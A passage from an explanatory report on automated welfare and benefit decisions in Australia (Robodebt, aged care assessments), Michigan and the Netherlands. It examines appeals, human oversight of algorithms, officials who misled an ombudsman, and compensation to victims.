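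The two sources don't match exactly, but the share is tiny on any of the figures. Kyrou's totals imply about one decision for every 1,500 of the 794,000 debts Carney counts, or one for every 800 of the 433,000 people in Beach's totals.

More people got a debt dropped before that stage. Under the version of the scheme that began in February 2017, about 48% of people who received a first letter ended up with no debt, according to the *Summary of the report* from the Attorney-General's Department. But nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review, lost and gave up, because searching those files as well was not feasible.

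Appeals were more common in Michigan. The agency's final review left out 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of its total for the period, that had already ended in an appeal. In 2015 it had taken back another 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge. If all 8,500 belonged to the same group of fraud cases, about a fifth of that group had been appealed. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they ruled on.

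In the Netherlands, there was at most about one court appeal for every 80 childcare benefits that officials cut or stopped. These figures cover only applications that the risk model selected.

### What stood between a person and a hearing?

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the American public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the difficulty of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme offers and requires. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, waiting and expense. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control. Herd and Moynihan wrote mainly about access to benefits and services, but an appeal involves the same costs, which are hardest to bear for people with little money, poor health or little experience with officials.

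People first had to discover that they had a Robodebt and work out what it was for, because the letters often went astray and explained little. Those who asked for help often reached temporary staff who knew little about the subject, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

In Michigan, people who called the number on their fraud letter rarely got through. The state auditor also found that the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

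Schneider writes that Centrelink refused to review some debts unless the person produced payslips or bank statements. At the end of 2016, parliament also removed a six-year limit on recovering social security debts, so people could face demands about even older jobs.

Even a person with all the right documents had to go through two internal reviews before the tribunal would hear the case. The official who had made the decision reconsidered it, and then a specialist officer reviewed it. The department had added the first review, although the law required only the second. Carney reports that internal reviews could take much longer than the department's 49-day target.

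He also says the department deliberately refused to issue final decisions, or delayed them when people pressed for one. Without a final decision, the department did not have to tell people about their right to an outside review, and the tribunal had nothing to review. People could either keep arguing with the department or drop the matter.

Many of the people affected did not want to challenge the decisions, because being accused of cheating the welfare system is shaming and complaining in public was risky. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, then the minister responsible for Robodebt, used information about individual recipients in the media to distract from criticism and discourage it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission called this an abuse of power.

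Paying could look easier than challenging a debt. The department passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention everything Centrelink could do to people who didn't pay. Some recipients took out loans or drew on their pension savings early to pay debts they may not have owed. In 2018 the government extended interest charges to more of these debts to encourage people to pay or agree to instalments.

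A lawyer would have helped, but a private lawyer's bill could easily exceed a debt of a few thousand dollars. Appeals have also failed to control automated welfare systems in other countries, partly because of complicated procedures and a lack of legal aid, according to research Carney cites.

The evidence does not show how much each barrier mattered. Carney notes that researchers have documented administrative burdens in Australian social security, but not yet in appeals. Some people presumably did not object because they did owe money or assumed the government's figures were right.

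### When does a false demand pay?

A simple illustrative model shows how an agency can profit from false demands even if it loses every time someone contests one. The model's only real figure is the collection rate of 43%, the share of the unlawfully asserted debts that the Australian government recovered, based on Beach's totals.

Suppose each false demand is for $2,000. Of the people who receive one, 5% contest it and win, and each contest costs the agency $3,000 in staff and legal time. The agency collects 43% of what it demands from everyone else:

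- collected: 95% × 43% × $2,000 = $817
- cost of contests: 5% × $3,000 = $150
- income per demand, before the cost of issuing it: $667

Whether the agency comes out ahead depends on what it spends to issue the demand:

| | A person investigates first | Software issues the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of issuing | $700 | $10 |
| Result for the agency | Loses $33 | Gains $657 |
| Share of people who must contest before the agency loses money | About 4% | About 22% |

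A demand for *D* dollars costs the agency *i* to issue. If a share *q* of people contest it, at a cost to the agency of *k* each, and the agency collects a share *r* of the money demanded from the rest, it gains (1 − *q*)*rD* − *qk* − *i* per demand. If software issues each demand for $10, sending out 100,000 false demands brings in $65.7 million. Even if one person in five contested, as may have happened in Michigan, the agency in this example would still make $78 per demand.

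The model's most important omission is that the agency might later have to refund what it collected. If it had to refund everything, it would lose $160 on each software-issued demand, plus any compensation. But an official who considered only money would still find the demand worthwhile unless they put the chance of a full refund above 80%. The government did eventually refund nearly everything it had recovered through Robodebt, but by then it had counted the expected savings in several budgets.

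The model also leaves out the cost of answering calls from angry people and the genuine debts that are the reason for checking anyone. It understates the value of an investigation, because an investigator would often find the mistake and never send the demand. The model shows that an agency loses a financial reason to be careful when decisions cost little and few people appeal, but it is not evidence that any official reasoned this way.

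### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings changed nothing

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter explained another advantage of large organisations in his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He contrasted "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, with "repeat players", who fight similar cases again and again. Someone with a single Robodebt needs to win that case, but a department with hundreds of thousands of debts cares more about keeping the rule it used to raise them. It can settle or quietly lose cases that threaten the rule and concentrate on those likely to set a helpful precedent.

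The tribunal's structure made it easy for the department to avoid a public ruling against Robodebt. Social security cases began at the tribunal's lower level, where hearings were private, the department normally did not attend, and decisions were not published. Either side could then ask for a fresh hearing at the upper level, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its reasons. A loss at the lower level cost the department one debt, but a loss at the upper level would have given everyone else a public ruling to rely on. Carney writes that the department appealed none of the roughly 210 rulings that Robodebt was unlawful.

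Carney made one of those rulings on 8 March 2017. Kyrou recounts that Carney had ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of the questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law.

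The department decided it had no grounds to appeal the ruling. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews and appeals, told the royal commission that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She accepted that by not appealing, the department had in effect admitted the ruling was correct. The government's rules for its own conduct in litigation required the department to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but the department did not.

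The department justified continuing the scheme by pointing out that some tribunal members accepted averaging. But Carney says in the University of Sydney interview *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's own data showed only 7% of its clients had the steady earnings for which averaging works.

The strongest evidence that the department was avoiding publicity is an internal recommendation from May 2018, which advised against challenging a ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The royal commission found that Social Services had escaped the bad publicity that would have followed if people had understood the rulings, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

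In early 2018 Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, learned of Carney's criticism and asked the department's chief lawyer, "Did we make an error?" The lawyer said no, although the department's own analysis a year earlier had found no convincing argument for averaging.

Warnings from outside lawyers had no more effect. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme at a legal conference, and a department lawyer emailed summaries to the chief lawyer as Hanks spoke. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission thought this advice would obviously have been a serious problem for the department's head. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalised. More than a year later, Human Services was still raising debts by averaging.

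### How officials misled the Ombudsman

An ombudsman can examine a whole scheme without waiting for one person to win a case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in early 2017. The royal commission considered this investigation one of the best opportunities to end the scheme, but found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. The Attorney-General's Department sets out the sequence of events.

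When Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017, they did not mention the department's legal advice from December 2014, which had cast doubt on averaging. Soon afterwards they asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for a new opinion, and she accepted averaging as a last resort. The royal commission concluded that she probably knew the new advice was wrong and had written it under pressure from a colleague.

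On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. Four days later Social Services sent the new advice but left out the old advice. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the paper that Scott Morrison signed in 2015, which said the plan would need a change in the law, and the Ombudsman's staff asked about it. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the plan to deal with the earlier concerns.

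In January, the acting head of Human Services had asked for legal advice on averaging. The royal commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, told staff to stop working on his request because she was worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) later found that one Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

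The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 gave substantial weight to a written assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful, which he had not checked. Both departments then quoted the report to defend Robodebt, and Tudge used it to deflect criticism.

Despite the deception, the Ombudsman's office bears some of the blame. It had seen the 2014 advice before it published the report, and it could have pressed harder on the contradiction. Carney writes that the office did not use strong powers it had and kept its doubts about legality out of its reports.

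The same thing happened two years later. In February 2019 the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent Leon a draft follow-up report with a section on whether the scheme was lawful. Leon replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that the section might influence a court case under way. Manthorpe removed the section. On 27 March the government's lawyers advised Leon's department that the woman who had brought the case had good prospects of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, and the report was published without the section.

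### The Dutch court that took the government's side

Challenges did not stop the Australian scheme because favourable rulings set no precedent. The Netherlands had clear precedents, but they favoured the benefits office. The highest court for these cases is a division of the Council of State, which had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. Once that court had accepted the all-or-nothing rule, parents had little chance of defeating it in the lower courts.

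On 23 October 2019 the court changed its position and held that officials could take account of what parents had paid. Parliament had not rewritten the law in the meantime, so the court could have read it this way earlier. The court reviewed its own part in the scandal in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021) and concluded that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

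Officials, as well as judges, had a chance to act. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised in a memo that the office had treated the parents in the CAF 11 case wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and the public did not learn of it until 2020. Five months after the memo, the national ombudsman also called for compensation in a report on the case, but the parents had to wait more than two years to receive it.

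### Why Michigan's judges could not fix the software

Michigan's administrative law judges could overturn a fraud finding, and they often did. But a ruling covered only the claimant at the hearing. It did not require the agency to change the questionnaire, stop spreading wages over 13 weeks or review other people's cases. After a judge blamed the software in Robert Kester's case in April 2014, the automatic decisions continued for another 16 months.

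A rising number of reversals on appeal should have alerted the agency to errors in its decisions. But most people never appealed, and MiDAS treated the lack of an appeal as confirmation that the decision was correct. The agency would have had to check a random sample of its own decisions to find out how often it was wrong about people who had not appealed.

### What finally stopped them?

**Australia.** Victoria Legal Aid challenged the use of averaging in the Federal Court, which could rule on the method. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, filed her case on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. In May, as the hearing approached, the government wiped out the debt, so the court had nothing left to decide. The royal commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling.

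Deanna Amato's case nearly ended the same way. The government reduced her debt to zero too, but it would not pay interest on the money it had already taken from her tax refund. Carney told the University of Sydney that this was the only reason her case went ahead. In October 2019 a barrister advised the department that it had no properly arguable defence. The court made its orders the following month, in the most important ruling on a scheme worth $1.763 billion.

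Court action need not take so long. Carney cites a 1977 case in which the High Court ruled within months on the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefit over the summer break. Robodebt lasted for years partly because a suitable case needed a willing claimant, free lawyers and a dispute that the government could not end before a court ruled. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider the public value of the work of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviews their funding.

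In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the childminding agency in the CAF 11 case, represented parents who used the agency and saw that officials had treated them as a group. From 2018 the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws reported on what the tax authority had done. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents and answers from ministers. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so his questions were harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

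The court changed its position amid this pressure, after parents had been describing the same hardship to the judges for years. The timing doesn't prove that the publicity changed the judges' minds.

**Michigan.** Lawyers and students at the University of Michigan's unemployment insurance clinic represented accused workers and saw the same faults in case after case. In April 2015 the United Auto Workers, one of the largest American unions, and several claimants sued in federal court, represented by the Sugar Law Center, a non-profit legal group in Detroit. A union is what Galanter calls a repeat player. It can outlast a single claimant in court, and because other members may later face the same accusation, it has a reason to care about the rule as well as the money owed to current claimants.

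The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. Its director attributed this to warnings from staff, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. But the agency was already defending that lawsuit in federal court, and in a settlement in early 2017 it agreed to review the cases of people who had never appealed.

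## Would human decision-makers have prevented the errors?

Human decision-makers would probably have prevented many of the errors in Australia and Michigan, partly because people could not have processed so many cases, but in the Netherlands officials made most of the damaging decisions. Adding an official to an automated process did little good when the official followed the same bad rule as the software.

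### Software or policy?

People who mainly blame software point to its speed and to the checks it removed. At the pace of the old manual checks, the department would have needed almost 22 years to reach the 433,000 people it pursued through Robodebt. Compliance officers would also have had a chance to notice mistakes before raising a debt.

Others mainly blame policy, because the software did what officials had designed it to do. They argue that blaming a rogue algorithm protects the people who chose the rules. Human Services chose averaging before programmers had finished the online system, and officials removed the legal warning from the Cabinet proposal. The Dutch cabinet rejected a hardship clause nine years before the risk model came into use.

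These explanations can both be true, because a rule can make a decision wrong while automation determines how many people receive it. One way to separate them is to look at how officials handled cases by hand.

Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers rarely averaged anyone's income without other evidence. Under the new policy, staff in the same department did so by hand when people had simply not replied, and the manual step that the department added in 2017 did not end the practice. The debts were wrong because of the policy, although the software explains much of why there were so many.

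Software played a smaller role in the Dutch case, since the risk model had selected fewer than one in five of the victims the government had recognised by mid-2022. The law did not require officials to apply the all-or-nothing rule, but an official who wanted to hold a parent liable for only a €300 gap, rather than the whole benefit, would have gone against the office's policy, its target for recouping money and, until October 2019, the highest administrative court.

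Michigan comes closest to a direct comparison. In its final review, the agency overturned 85% of the fraud findings the computer made alone and 44% of those the computer started and then referred to an investigator. If the investigators caused the whole difference, sending them all 40,195 computer-only cases would have reduced the number overturned from about 34,200 to about 17,700.

But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. Claimants who answered "Other" on the questionnaire left the automatic process, while those who did not reply stayed in it, so investigators may have seen more cases in which the claimant had explained what happened.

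Even if the lower figure is accurate, the agency could not support nearly 10,000 fraud findings in which an investigator took part. In the agency's interim figures for such cases, most of the reversed findings had been based on averaged wages, so the investigators had often relied on the same averages as the software.

### Do officials defer to algorithms?

People who check a computer's results may also show what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice even when other information suggests that it is wrong.

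In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants made a decision about renewing teachers' contracts, using a score that predicted each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some learned that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that a human expert had. The researchers also tested whether participants followed the score more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority.

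| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The experiments show that participants gave advice no more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. They do not show that people resist bad advice, because participants could have followed both equally blindly. The Dutch benefits office's later comparison of 2,400 files is consistent with the experiments, since it found no sign that officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them.

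The result on stereotypes is more worrying because it suggests that adding a person could make the outcome less fair. An official who already suspects a particular group might act on a high risk score for one of its members but question the same score for somebody else. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefit scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, and that effect may fade.

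An imaginary decision about teachers also leaves out much of what officials face at work, such as backlogs, managers and savings targets. Staff in Australia and Michigan may have accepted averaged wages because their agencies told them to. If so, training them to be more sceptical of computers would have changed little.

### When oversight protects a bad system

Many governments respond to concerns about automation by promising to keep a person involved. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that an official be able to override the result, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

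Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms wrongly assume people can tell when an algorithm has made a mistake. Research generally finds that people are poor at this, so they overrule good advice and accept bad advice. The promise of oversight can therefore make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. It also lets an agency or software company shift blame to the official who made the final decision.

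Michigan's defence in the Mendyk case fits this description. The state argued that an examiner had made decisions that the software completed within seconds. Similarly, the manual step added to Robodebt let the department say it had improved the scheme while it kept averaging people's income.

But the research Green relies on is less relevant to some of the errors in these cases. Predicting whether a stranger will commit fraud is difficult for anyone, but an official who has the payslips can easily see that someone with no job in March earned no wages that month. People can be bad at correcting predictions and still be good at catching this sort of mistake.

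Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of human oversight works. He then wants the public to have a chance to review and approve the plan. He does not conclude that governments should remove the official and trust the software.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam came fairly close to this approach with Smart Check, a model for choosing which applications for social assistance to investigate. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city knew what had happened to families in the childcare benefit scandal and wanted to avoid repeating it.

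Its designers used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. They left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's background. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how much each piece of information contributes to the score. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

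The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though it did not use nationality. The designers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which largely removed the difference.

In 2023 the city tested the new version on real applications for about three months while caseworkers assessed the same applications as usual. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was hardly any better at finding those who needed investigating. The city had wanted fairer and more accurate checks on fewer people, and it abandoned the project after spending about €500,000.

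The caseworkers may still have been biased. The first version of the model was trained on investigations that city staff had chosen and carried out, so it may have picked up bias from them. The model's failure left applicants with the old process and any faults it had.

Amsterdam's main advantage over the other governments was that it was willing to act on a bad result. Australia's Human Services department launched Robodebt even though its own 2014 comparison had shown that averaging almost always gave the wrong amount.

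### Australia removes the override

Two years after the Robodebt royal commission reported, Australia took away human assessors' power to correct an algorithm used in Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for services to help older people stay in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025, the algorithm, which is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), has decided how much funding each person gets.

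An assessor interviews the older person, for up to three hours if their needs are complex, and enters the answers. About 24% of these assessments take place by phone, according to *What are human assessors good for*, a Medical Republic report on a Senate hearing in early 2026. The algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, based on what the person can do, how well they are managing with their existing help, and anything that complicates their situation. A separate algorithm rates how urgently the person needs help, which affects how long they wait.

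The tool uses fixed rules and no machine learning, and the health department has stressed that it is not artificial intelligence. That matters little to an older person whose assessor disagrees with the result but cannot change it.

Assessors had expected to be able to override the algorithm. They could do so in a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people, and the department promised them the same power in its early guidance for the real programme. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove that power.

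The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released internal documents, including its talking points for assessment organisations from the day before the launch. In these, the department told assessors to accept the algorithm's result whenever they recommended ongoing help at home. The software still had an override button, but assessors could use it only for other kinds of care, such as short-term programmes, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. The department made no exception for First Nations people. It planned to monitor the button's use and raise any improper use with the organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

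The same documents contain a warning about the evidence behind the algorithm. In 2023 the department had collected 22,002 trial assessments, which it later cited as a reason to trust the tool. Taylor Fry, a consultancy the department hired to review the data, mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside funding assessments instead of setting funding directly. The consultants advised running such a system for a time, as a prudent step, before it affected anyone's money. They did not examine whether it would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

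At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the official who signs each decision serves. Julia Atkinson of the health department replied that the official checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She also confirmed that the algorithm does not use anything assessors write in their own words. Assessors use those notes to plan a person's care, but the notes cannot affect how much care the government pays for.

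### Is a consistent result a better one?

The department's best argument is that assessors were inconsistent. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors put about 20–25% of home care recipients at the highest funding level, but in some parts of the country the share was as high as 60%. He also said $4 billion in unspent funds suggested that some people had received more than they needed.

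Differences that large are hard to explain by need alone, so the department had a problem to solve. Neighbours who are treated unequally also have difficulty detecting or challenging it. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave funding unspent because they cannot find a provider.

But an algorithm can be consistent and wrong. If two people need level 6 and it gives both level 5, it treats them equally, but neither gets enough help. Hal Swerissen, a professor of public health, says in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* that an error of one level can change a person's funding by $5,300 to $20,000 a year.

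Swerissen explains that designers should ideally assess a large number of people, record what care they then receive, and check whether it meets their needs. He found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the IAT. Experts had instead used people's answers to estimate how much help they would need.

He also warns that errors can accumulate, because the IAT combines 11 established questionnaires and tests. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right in only 57% of assessments (0.95¹¹). This calculation exaggerates the problem, since assessors do not use every test with every person and one wrong score may not change the funding level. Even so, evidence that each test works on its own is not enough to show that the algorithm's final result is accurate.

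Kathy Eagar led the design of the system Australia uses to fund residential aged care, so she does not object to classifying people's needs. Her article *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* argues that the government has replaced clinical judgment on the basis of anecdotes and has not made the case for trusting the algorithm more.

The government could have dealt with inconsistency without removing the override. Swerissen suggests using the algorithm as a guide, letting assessors override it when circumstances justify it, and studying those overrides to improve the algorithm. If assessors in one region raised people's funding far more often than those elsewhere, the department could look into why.

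### Complaints and political pressure

*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that older people and their families made 989 requests for review in about seven months, compared with 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year, or around ten times as many a month. The law and the funding programme changed at the same time as the tool, so the algorithm may not explain the entire increase.

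By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

Of the 224 reviewed decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. This is not the algorithm's overall error rate, because people are more likely to request a review when they have good reason to think the result is wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, fewer than one person in 100 requested a review.

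People have 28 days to request a review, which can take up to 90 days, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). HelloCare, a trade site strongly critical of the tool, also reports that a 91-year-old man died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had allowed. The article does not show whether faster help would have kept him alive.

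In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), from the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, urged the Ombudsman to examine the algorithm as well as the complaints.

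Politicians from several parties signed a letter asking the government to restore human oversight. Liao counts 21 who signed, while HelloCare reports more than 100. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let assessors change results they judged wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. When an interviewer asked Sam Rae, the aged care minister, whether a human could override the algorithm, he replied that "an algorithm is just a process".

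Critics also called the tool another Robodebt. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that the comparison is imperfect because an assessor still speaks to the older person before the algorithm produces a result. The IAT also does not accuse anyone of owing money. But an assessor who spots a mistake and cannot act on it may be of little use to the older person.

### What the government conceded

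On 3 June the government announced faster assessments for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were deteriorating. The change helped one group, which had a well-organised charity, but people with other fast-progressing illnesses still depended on the algorithm.

Later that month the government made it easier to correct mistakes in a completed assessment. The department's instructions from October 2025 had already allowed corrections within 42 days, although HelloCare writes that there had previously been no way to make them without a formal review. Now, if a second assessment leads to a different funding level, the assessor's manager decides which level is more appropriate. The manager can choose only between these two results, which come from the same algorithm, and cannot pick a higher level if both are too low.

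In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) criticised the programme more broadly. The Inspector-General, who independently monitors the aged care system, accepted that the algorithm was meant to make decisions consistent, but thought it and other features of the programme also served to ration care and limit spending. She considered complaints an inadequate safeguard because they place the burden on older people after the harm has occurred, and some older people are too unwell or intimidated to complain.

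The Ombudsman published his findings on 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarised them. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to follow two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. One was to give people a route to review and plain-language explanations, and to make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

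He said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it, but acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for one of its three stages. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

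The department defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and the assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that the trial had tested an earlier version of the tool under earlier legislation. But he did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody has established how often the algorithm gives people the wrong level of care.

His main recommendation was to change the law so that the official who signs the decision can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this. The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and it has ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. At the end of October 2026, almost a year after the launch, assessors still could not override a funding level they believed to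 be wrong.

### What an official needs in order to make a difference

An official can correct a wrong result only if they have the authority to change it, the time to examine it, enough information to recognise the mistake, and no reason to fear disagreeing. Suppose software makes 100 wrong decisions. Officials have time to examine 60 of them properly, enough information to recognise 30 of those as wrong, and feel safe enough to object to 20 of those 30. They can correct those 20 only if they have the authority to override the software.

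If a proper check took two hours, reviewing Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week would have required more than 1,000 full-time staff, and avoiding that work was much of the scheme's appeal. An agency that promises to review every case but hires only a few dozen people has in effect decided that most reviews will be superficial. Aged care assessors also work under pressure. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

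Officials also need to know more than the software's conclusion. Dutch staff checking an application knew that the risk model had rated it risky, but not why. Information from the person affected can matter even more, because an official who sees only the averaged wages that the software used cannot tell that they are wrong.

The last condition is easy to overlook because an agency can discourage disagreement without punishing anyone. Dutch managers had a yearly target for recouping money, which gave them little reason to welcome leniency. Australian assessment organisations hold government contracts, and the department told them it would monitor how they used the override button. Officials also have a reason to follow the software, because they can blame it for a mistake but have to take responsibility if they override it.

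An agency can check whether its staff feel free to disagree with the software by recording how often they do so and having an independent reviewer examine a sample of cases. A very low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that staff are afraid to question it, and only the sample would show which. When senators asked how often officials had challenged the aged care algorithm's results, the health department could not tell them.

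## What did the victims receive, and who was held responsible?

All three governments refunded money they had wrongly taken and later paid compensation, in most cases many years after the harm. Few people were held personally responsible. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two officials had acted corruptly, but no minister or official is known to have faced criminal charges in any of the three places.

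### Why Australia settled twice

Katherine Prygodicz and other Robodebt recipients began a class action in November 2019, on the day the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone. They argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about $112 million, on top of the refunds, for people from whom the government had recovered money. That is an average of about $294 for each of the 381,000 people.

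The royal commission then made public thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the settlement. They argued that the court would not have approved $112 million if it had known what the documents showed officials knew. The government agreed to a new settlement at a mediation in July 2025, before the appeal was heard, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

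The government will pay up to $548.5 million under the new settlement: $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payments. People keep what they received from the first settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The package that included the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

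Part of the compensation goes to Omni Bridgeway, a company that funds lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. It asked for $71.25 million, and Beach allowed $35 million, about six times the $5.9 million it had spent or owed. He accepted that without its money the case might never have gone ahead, which would have left the victims with only the first settlement.

### Who gets what

The new settlement puts people into categories according to what happened to their debt:

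| Category | What happened | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The debt relied on averaging, but the government recovered nothing | $1,000, with proof of loss |
| 2 | The debt relied entirely on averaging, and the government recovered some or all of it | $1,750 |
| 3(a) | The government recalculated the debt without averaging, and it was less than the sum recovered | $1,750 |
| 3(b) | The recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum recovered | $1,000, with proof of loss |
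| 4 | The person answered a Robodebt letter, and the department used their own income details to calculate the debt | None |
| 5 | Someone close to the person died, and a Robodebt materially contributed to the death | None (individual assessment only) |

Someone who had paid the average of almost $2,000 would therefore get that money back, plus a few hundred dollars from the first settlement and $1,750 from the second.

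People in categories 1 to 3 can choose an individual assessment instead. It can cover financial losses beyond the refunded debt, up to $20,000 for distress and similar harm, up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and aggravated damages with no upper limit. Category 5 is new and open only to people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death.

Some objectors complained that category 4 gets nothing. Another argued that victims should not have to prove their illness, because many had been too poor to see a doctor or too unwell to keep records at the time. This resembles the original problem of the old payslips, although the claimants now have lawyers. Beach expected Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, to take a sensible approach to missing documents.

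Unlike the first settlement, the second also required people to register. About 116,000 did so, or 34.4% of those covered. Beach did not treat this rate as a sign of support or dissatisfaction, partly because many of the people affected struggle with any bureaucracy. By September 2026, about 125,000 people were due to share the money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is around $3,500 each on average after Omni Bridgeway's share, though most people will probably choose the smaller fixed payments.

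AAP reported that victims would receive their compensation before the end of 2026, but the court's timetable is slower. Beach's judgment estimates that Gordon Legal will finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the fixed payments will end in March 2027 and the individual payments won't start until mid-2028. By then, some people will have waited 13 years since the first debts.

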